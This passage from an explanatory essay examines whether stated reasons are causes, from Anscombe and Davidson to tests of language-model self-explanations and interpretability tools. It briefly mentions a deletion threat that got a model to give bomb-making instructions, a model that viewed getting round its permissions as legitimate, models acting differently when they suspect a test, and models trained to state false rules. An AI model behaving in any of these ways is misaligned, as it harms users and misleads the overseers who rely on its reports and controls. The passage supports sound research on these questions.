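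Anscombe concludes that "a motive is not a cause at all". Singh explains in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that, for Anscombe, giving a motive means interpreting an action by showing why it made sense to the person acting. On this view, Ruth's answer interprets her click and doesn't report which event in her mind led to it. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him. If the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the detective has made a mistake in the list, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has bought the wrong things. Ruth's knowledge of what she is doing resembles the shopping list because it guides what she does.

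People can still challenge Ruth's answer. According to Anscombe, someone can't claim to be doing one thing to achieve another while accepting that it won't work. Suppose Ruth says she is rejecting the paper to stop doctors from reading it, and her assistant points out that it is already online. If Ruth agrees that rejecting it won't stop anyone from reading it, but still wants to reject it, she must have some other purpose.

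### Davidson's reply

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) opens with his 1963 reply to Anscombe and others who denied that reasons are causes. He analyses a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, Ruth rejects a paper submitted to a journal. She wants to keep unreliable results out of the journal and also wants to hurt the author, and she believes that rejecting the paper will help her do both. Either reason would make sense of the rejection, but she may have acted on only one of them. Davidson argues that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action, and that his opponents had not explained what else "because" could mean in such explanations.

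He agrees that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but thinks they can be wrong, particularly when they have two reasons and like only one of them. In his example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led them to do it. Ruth could likewise cite the sample sincerely when she had acted out of dislike.

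Davidson also denies that such a causal claim requires a known law connecting reasons with actions. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if he can't predict which blows will break which windows. One reason can also outweigh another. Ruth may reject this paper for its small sample and next week accept one with nine patients because the disease is very rare. This one apparent exception doesn't show that she gave a false reason for rejecting the first paper.

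*Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything, but that people now often regard the causal view as obviously true.

The causal view has a well-known difficulty, though. Suppose Ruth wants to hurt the author and knows that clicking "reject" would do it. The thought unnerves her so much that her hand slips and she clicks. Her desire and belief caused the click, but she didn't reject the paper intentionally, let alone for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and wanting this unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. A reason must cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out how.

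In later work that Singh quotes, Anscombe replied that any causal connection would still leave open whether the person had acted for the sake of the end. Singh thinks her view avoids this problem by treating the reason as part of the action rather than as a separate cause of it, but mentions a 2011 argument that non-causal views face a similar problem.

Deviant chains show that causing an action isn't enough to make something the reason for it, but they leave open whether a reason must be a cause. Anscombe's alternative doesn't easily account for Ruth's two motives. Singh thinks Anscombe must deny that people can be mistaken about the reasons they acted on, and expects many readers to find this hard to accept. It would be especially hard to accept if Ruth had never rejected a friend's paper for having only 12 patients. But Anscombe may not have trusted everything people say about their reasons.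 In *Intention*, she discusses a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says he was only doing his job, and she asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are.

### Reasons as commitments

Ruth's answer may also be partly a promise. McGeer argues in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* that when people say what they think or want, they consider what they ought to think and commit themselves to behaving accordingly, rather than describing themselves as an observer would. Other people then hold them to it. If Ruth tells one author that 12 patients are too few and then accepts a friend's paper with 12, she needs to put things right by explaining the difference, withdrawing her statement, apologising or changing how she decides.

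McGeer shares much of this view with the philosopher Richard Moran, who in 2001 traced people's authority over their beliefs to their ability to make up their minds by weighing reasons. In *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015), Strijbos and de Bruin think that weighing reasons often isn't enough. They imagine a parent who keeps concluding that time with the children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually the parent's spouse wants a change of habits, not another sound conclusion. Ruth might do better to hide authors' names from herself than to resolve again to ignore them. Strijbos and de Bruin prefer McGeer's version to Moran's because it includes this kind of self-management.

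They conclude that whether an explanation is adequate depends partly on whether the speaker lives up to it. This standard is sensible for deciding whether to trust Ruth in future, but her later conduct can't change why she rejected the paper that Friday. If she rejected it out of dislike and then applied a strict rule about sample sizes for ten years, what she told the first author would still be false. She might have adopted the rule because she had given that explanation. Her decisions before she gave it are therefore better evidence of why she rejected his paper.

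### Did psychologists ask for reasons and mark them as causes?

The psychologist Allan Buss complained in 1978 that researchers who study how people explain behaviour had confused causes with reasons. Applied to the stocking experiment, his complaint would be that shoppers gave a reason when asked why they had chosen a pair, and Nisbett and Wilson marked it wrong because it wasn't the cause. Don Locke and Donald Pennington's 1982 article on the same dispute, *Reasons and Other Causes*, implies in its title that reasons are causes too, as Davidson had argued.

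The philosopher Adriana Renero made a related criticism in December 2025, in *Telling Just What We Know*. She argues that sceptics look for the causes of the decision process instead of the process itself, and that they also equate introspection with reasoning and retrospection. A shopper who answers after choosing has to remember or work out what she did, so her mistakes may be failures of memory or reasoning. This makes the experiment a poor test of introspection. But people nearly always explain their choices afterwards, so this criticism doesn't make their explanations any more reliable.

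Sceptics can reply that the stockings were identical, so a difference in quality couldn't have been the reason for preferring one pair. The same objection would apply to Ruth if she accepted one paper with 12 patients and rejected another just like it. The small sample might justify the rejection, but it couldn't explain why she treated the two papers differently.

The reply assumes that the shoppers were explaining why they preferred one pair to the others. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, point out that the meaning of a "why" question depends on the alternatives being considered. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, or why he ate the apple rather than something else. So praise for the knit may explain only why a shopper was happy with her pair. But the interviewers had asked shoppers to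 pick the best pair, so a comparison with the other three was the natural reading.

The shopper may also have believed, wrongly, that her pair was better knitted. Davidson allows false beliefs to be part of a person's reason. In one of his examples, a man boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to go to London, England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. The pair's position may have made it seem better knitted, in which case position caused her belief and the belief was part of her reason. Strijbos and de Bruin, following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, think instead that the shoppers had not judged their pair to be better before choosing it. The experiment can't show which account is right. Asking shoppers to describe each pair as they handled it might help, though it could also change how they chose.

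Whichever account is right, nearly all the shoppers also denied that position had affected their choice. This denial is a claim about causes, so distinguishing reasons from causes doesn't make it more accurate.

### Does a model give reasons or only justifications?

Suppose Ruth's journal starts using a language model to screen papers, and the model rejects one with the same explanation, that the sample was too small. Herrewijnen and colleagues treat such explanations as products of a model's ability to justify decisions. Eftekharizadeh's test showed that a model can justify even an answer that an experimenter wrote. A good argument for rejecting the paper is therefore not evidence that the argument played any part in the rejection.

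It is also debatable whether models have the desires and beliefs that make up a reason in Davidson's sense. A tester can leave that question open and still find out whether sample size affects the model's decisions in the way a reason would, for example by submitting many versions of the paper. The table gives invented rejection rates.

| Version of the paper | Rejected if the author is unknown | Rejected if the author is famous |
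|---|---|---|
| 12 patients | 90% | 25% |
| 1,200 patients | 20% | 20% |

The small sample raises the rejection rate by 70 percentage points for an unknown author, so the model's explanation probably identifies a real cause. But the same sample hardly matters for a famous author. The explanation would be true of the unknown author's paper, but it would mislead him if he thought the same standard applied to everyone. GPT-5.2's stated principle in the driving dilemma failed in a similar way.

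Even if the small sample mattered equally for both authors, the model might not be treating it as a reason. It might have learned only that the number 12 tends to appear in rejected papers, which would be a kind of deviant causal chain. To check, the tester could write "a dozen" instead of "12", or mention 12 hospitals in a paper with 1,200 patients. If the model treats the small sample as a reason, neither edit should change its decision, but the model should become more lenient if the paper explains that only 12 people in the world have the disease. These tests can't define the "right way" for a reason to cause a decision, but they can rule out some wrong ones.

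McGeer's idea of commitment is harder to apply, because a model in a new session has no record of the explanation it gave an earlier author. Tests in new sessions show how the model already tends to decide. To find out whether giving an explanation commits the model to anything, the tester has to keep the explanation in the conversation and submit the next paper there. If the model then applies its stated standard more consistently than it does in new sessions, giving the explanation has changed its behaviour. The model would be more predictable within that conversation, but this wouldn't show that its original explanation was true.

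### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model might give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. Experiments could compare people who receive explanations with people who don't, measuring how accurately and quickly they decide and how often they overrule good advice. Their opinion paper includes no such experiment.

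Herrewijnen and colleagues say that actionability should complement faithfulness, not replace it, because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of a model's reasoning. Whether both pieces of advice can be right depends on how people use the explanation. If Ruth uses the model's comments as a list of possible faults, it doesn't matter what made the model reject the paper, because she can count the patients herself.

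The author, however, needs to know what would change the decision. If the model reacted to his being unknown, he could spend two years recruiting more patients without changing the decision. Someone checking the journal for favouritism also needs to know the cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves suggest using self-explanations to audit and contest automated decisions, and those uses depend on faithfulness.

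Asking users whether an explanation was helpful would be a poor test of actionability. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They propose measuring the decisions people make, which would be a better test, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights could pass it too.

### Which disputes could more data end?

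If Ruth judged enough papers, some with the authors' names hidden, the results could show whether she is harsher on people she dislikes. Similar experiments could show whether a stocking's position makes it seem better knitted, and whether a model applies its stated standard to famous authors. Disagreements about these questions are about what happens, so more causal data could lead people to agree.

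More data would not settle the dispute between Anscombe and Davidson. They could agree on everything that happened in Ruth's office that Friday, including every event in her brain, and still disagree about whether her reason was a cause. Experiments also could not settle whether an explanation should be judged partly by whether the person who gave it sticks to it afterwards. That depends on whether the person asking "why" wants to understand a past decision or to know what to expect in future.

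In everyday conversation, the listener's expectations give some guidance on whether a stated reason is also a claim about cause. Harding and colleagues argue that "because" conveys that one thing depended on another, typically as an effect depends on its cause. An author who reads that his paper was rejected "because the sample was too small" will therefore assume that a larger sample might have helped. If Ruth knows she would have rejected the paper anyway, she is misleading him, even if the small sample fully justifies her decision.

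He can avoid the ambiguity by asking something more specific than "why". If he asks what is wrong with the paper, he is asking for a justification, which he can check by rereading the paper. If he asks whether Ruth would have accepted it with 1,200 patients, he is asking about a cause. Ruth can only give her opinion about that, but if a model made the decision, he can change the number of patients and submit the paper again.

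## How far has access to a model's internals settled disputes?

If the author whose paper the model rejected resubmits it several times with 1,200 patients and the model still rejects it, he has good evidence, without white-box access, that a larger sample would not have gotten the paper accepted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that tests like this reveal nothing about the mechanism. For example, a tester might find that threatening a model with deletion gets it to give bomb-making instructions. She would know that the safeguard had failed, but not why, or how to improve it. Developers therefore have a good reason to examine the model's internals. But disputes about an explanation are often only about whether something mattered, and it is less obvious that internal evidence helps with those.

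### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues tested this in August 2026, using results from CHIVE, their system for finding the causes of odd behaviour by editing prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers had already made the edit and rerun the model, so they knew whether it was.

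In some versions of the test, Opus could also consult one of three tools up to five times. One was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words. The third was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, including repeats of the test with two other predictors. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a true claim as more probable than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

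| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool led to better predictions than the transcript alone, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and the tools were no more useful for predicting Qwen3-8B.

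The tools changed Opus's verdict on roughly a tenth of the claims, so it wasn't simply ignoring them. Their output almost always described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other, which Karvonen and colleagues think is the problem. The researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the transcript.

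An autoencoder's descriptions can also mislead. In one case, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in its instructions. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. With the descriptions, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change the channel Gemma looked up, although it had leaned slightly towards the right answer when it had only the transcript.

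Earlier studies had found these tools useful on models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word. A tester can find the word by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. The causes of ordinary behaviour, however, are usually in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* because it was first in a list, its position was plain from the prompt, and a tool would have had to show that the position affected the choice.

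### Why the researchers still value the tools

Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. The test covered only causes that a prompt edit could change. The predictor couldn't change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says the result counts against the tools but didn't test the strongest case for them.

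That case arises when prompt edits are hard to make. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested, and not say so. To check this by editing, a tester would need a prompt that looks real, and it is hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone. A model might also give an answer with a flaw too subtle for people to notice, even though its activations show that it recognises the flaw.

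Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. A recent card concluded that a model had viewed getting round its permissions as a legitimate strategy. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have got round them if it had not viewed this as legitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive evidence. That seems right, because although failure on simple behaviours doesn't show that the tools fail on harder ones, there is no comparable test in which they succeed on those.

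Another defence is that the tools suggest causes for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In these cases, picking the right cause from a short list was harder than coming up with the list, though four cases are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything surprising.

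### Where internal evidence improved predictions

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, got a more favourable result for one kind of tool. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, each by its own hidden rule. Every input had ten fields, and each rule used between one and four of them. Some copies also learned to state their rule truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. For example, a copy in the last group might decide based on whether logging was off, but say it had decided based on whether the user had access to tools.

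GPT-5.1 then received ten decisions by one copy, with or without further evidence, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second model applied this rule to new inputs. The table shows how often its predictions matched the copy's decisions.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
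| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, a refined form of gradient-based attribution, raised prediction accuracy by about four to six points over using the ten decisions alone. It gave the best predictions in the table when the copy's explanation was false or missing. When the explanation was true, predictions based on it were better than those based on relevance patching.

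Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the non-gradient tools they analysed. The scores from several of those tools mostly reflected which field was being scored. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' diagnosis, because a gradient estimates the effect of a change, while the other tools mainly describe what is present.

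The advantage depends partly on how little other information the predictor had. The ten inputs were random, and nobody could choose new ones. A tester who could choose inputs would change one field at a time. Circuit tracing, the approach behind the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, did poorly, but this is weak evidence of how well it works when used carefully. The Haiku researchers checked their diagrams by changing activations, whereas GPT-5.1 had to work from automatically generated output.

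Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied answers that agreed with a hint the model's reasoning never mentioned. Some of these answers depended on the hint, and others would have been the same without it. They trained classifiers on activations from the end of the reasoning to tell the two kinds apart. These did better than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning, although the gap was narrow for one of the three models tested. Classifiers that used only activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

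The comparison favours the classifiers because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano worked from instructions. It would be fairer to compare them with a classifier trained on the written reasoning. The labels came from rerunning the model without the hint. Those reruns showed whether the hint mattered, and the classifiers learned to predict the result. Their predictions could still be useful for flagging doubtful answers before a rerun.

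### Reading activations and changing them

Mirtaheri and Belkin could also read from the activations which option the hint had named. In Qwen3-8B, on one set of questions, a classifier's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it settles on an answer. But at the end of the reasoning, they could read the hinted option with high accuracy even when the model had not followed the hint, so its presence in the activations doesn't show that it determined the answer.

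To find out whether information inside a model affects its decisions, a tester has to change that information. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports experiments that first detected such information and then changed it. Before two open models had written any reasoning, classifiers could predict from their activations whether they would decide to call an outside tool, with scores above 0.90 on both sets of tasks. The researchers then added patterns to those early activations to push the models towards or away from a call. This influenced the decisions, though not in every example, and pushing harder against a call made little difference on one set of tasks. The result is evidence against assuming that decisions start in the written reasoning. It doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, since a model can lean towards one answer early and still switch to another.

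*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that a model's activations were readable but hard to use for control. A classifier could use the activations at the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning to estimate how settled it was on an action, with a correlation of 0.77. Adding a direction associated with a different action made the model switch to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another run produced the switch in 20.8% of cases. The classifier estimated how decided the model was, while the edits tried to change what it decided, which slightly weakens the contrast between the results.

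### Does the explanation draw on the cause of the answer?

A model computes its explanation after its answer, so evidence about the answer may not apply to the explanation. In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence that the later computation draws on the expert's sentence, which named a wrong answer. On 2,116 questions, the sentence raised the frequency of that answer by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. Explanations credited the expert in 6.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and at most 1.8% for the other three models in the study. Since an explanation can depend on the sentence without mentioning it, Eftekharizadeh tried three kinds of internal evidence, each with its own control.

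If a few components account for most of the sentence's effect on the explanation, they may be the ones that use the sentence. But some components matter for producing any fluent text, so the control was a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. In the deciding check, the leading components had 1.85 times the effect of the random set, less than the factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance.

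Another sign would be that activations copied from the answering run change the explanation. Copying them shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word about 19% as much as changing the option in the expert's sentence does, but this happened because the activations were copied onto the wrong words. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted the probabilities just as much, so the effect didn't depend on what the expert had said. After Eftekharizadeh lined up the texts, the difference between the effects of the two sets of activations was close to zero, with a margin of error of a few percentage points.

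The most precise test looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the expert named. Let $\beta_X$ be the estimated contribution of naming option X to the activations $h$ at the end of the question. The direction from X to another wrong option, X′, is

$$v = \frac{\beta_{X'} - \beta_X}{\lVert \beta_{X'} - \beta_X \rVert}$$

On new questions, these estimates accounted for 94 to 97% of the variation in how the activations changed when the expert named a different option. Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the activations that lay along this direction:

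$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), for example, erasing leaves (0, 4).

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction moved the probabilities for the explanation's first word 0.28% as far as changing the expert's sentence does. This is tiny but reliably above zero, and clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with typical activation statistics. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting after scrambling which option the expert had named in each training question. Erasing the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, which failed the rule fixed in advance that this share be reliably below 50%. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and Qwen3-8B showed a smaller effect than Llama-3.2-3B that also failed its controls.

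The scrambled control may be too strict, however, because the scrambled fit still used the real changes in activations from naming different options. Its direction therefore probably overlaps with the directions that distinguish the options, and erasing it may have removed some of the same information. The control shows that the effect isn't specific to the fitted direction, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to what the expert said.

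### One qualified pass

Eftekharizadeh later added Llama-3.2-1B, in which the expert's sentence raised the named answer by only 29.7 points. Erasing the direction had no reliable effect. Eftekharizadeh also replaced the activations' value along that direction with the value from a run where the expert named another option. This moved the explanation's probabilities about 0.05% as far as changing the sentence does, but the effect was larger than in both controls in all three repetitions, so the model passed under the rules fixed in advance.

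Eftekharizadeh gives two reasons not to read much into this. First, the edits differed in size, even though every direction had length 1. Erasing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4), for instance, removes a component of length 3, while erasing (0, 1) removes one of length 4. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacements along the fitted direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as those along the random one. The larger edits may have had larger effects simply because of their size. Second, the answer to be explained stayed the same throughout, so changing the option the expert named also made the expert disagree with that answer. That disagreement may have affected the explanation.

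The failures in the other three models leave open whether their explanations drew on the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such use is "not established", because the direction test covered one direction, at one token, in one layer. The expert's choice was easiest to read in that layer, but the model may use it elsewhere. The expert's sentence also stayed in the prompt, so attention could carry the information to the explanation without going through the edited token. The model could store the information in a form that no single direction captures.

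### Which disputes has this evidence changed?

The clearest case of internal evidence overturning an explanation is still Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. Its answer was correct, and nothing in the transcript suggested that it had used a different method. Internal evidence has also corrected a conclusion drawn from editing text. Kang and colleagues' work on attention suggested that GPT-OSS-20B relies on its written working more than the edits had implied. In Ferrara's experiments, when models denied that their activations had been changed, classifiers indicated otherwise, but Ferrara had made the changes and already knew the denials were false.

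Evidence that confirms a self-explanation is harder to find. Swapping Texas for California inside Haiku would support an explanation that mentioned Texas, and Guo and colleagues used patches to link a model's answers to its claims about a hint. Neither result shows that a model observed the step it reported.

In the table, the dispute is about a model that gave the answer an expert had suggested.

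| Dispute | Evidence that can settle it | What leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the expert's sentence matter? | Many reruns with and without it | Another cause that was also enough; influences that nobody can cleanly edit, such as an unspoken suspicion of a test |
| By which route did it affect the answer? | Changes to activations, compared with matched controls | Activations that are readable but have no effect; several accounts that predict the same results |
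| Did the explanation draw on it? | A change to the activations representing the expert's choice that affects the explanation more than equally large control edits do | An explanation that doesn't mention the expert; a failed test of one route; no clean positive result so far |
| Was it the model's reason? | Related prompts can show whether the model treats expert opinion consistently as a reason | Disagreement about whether models have reasons, and whether a reason must be a cause |
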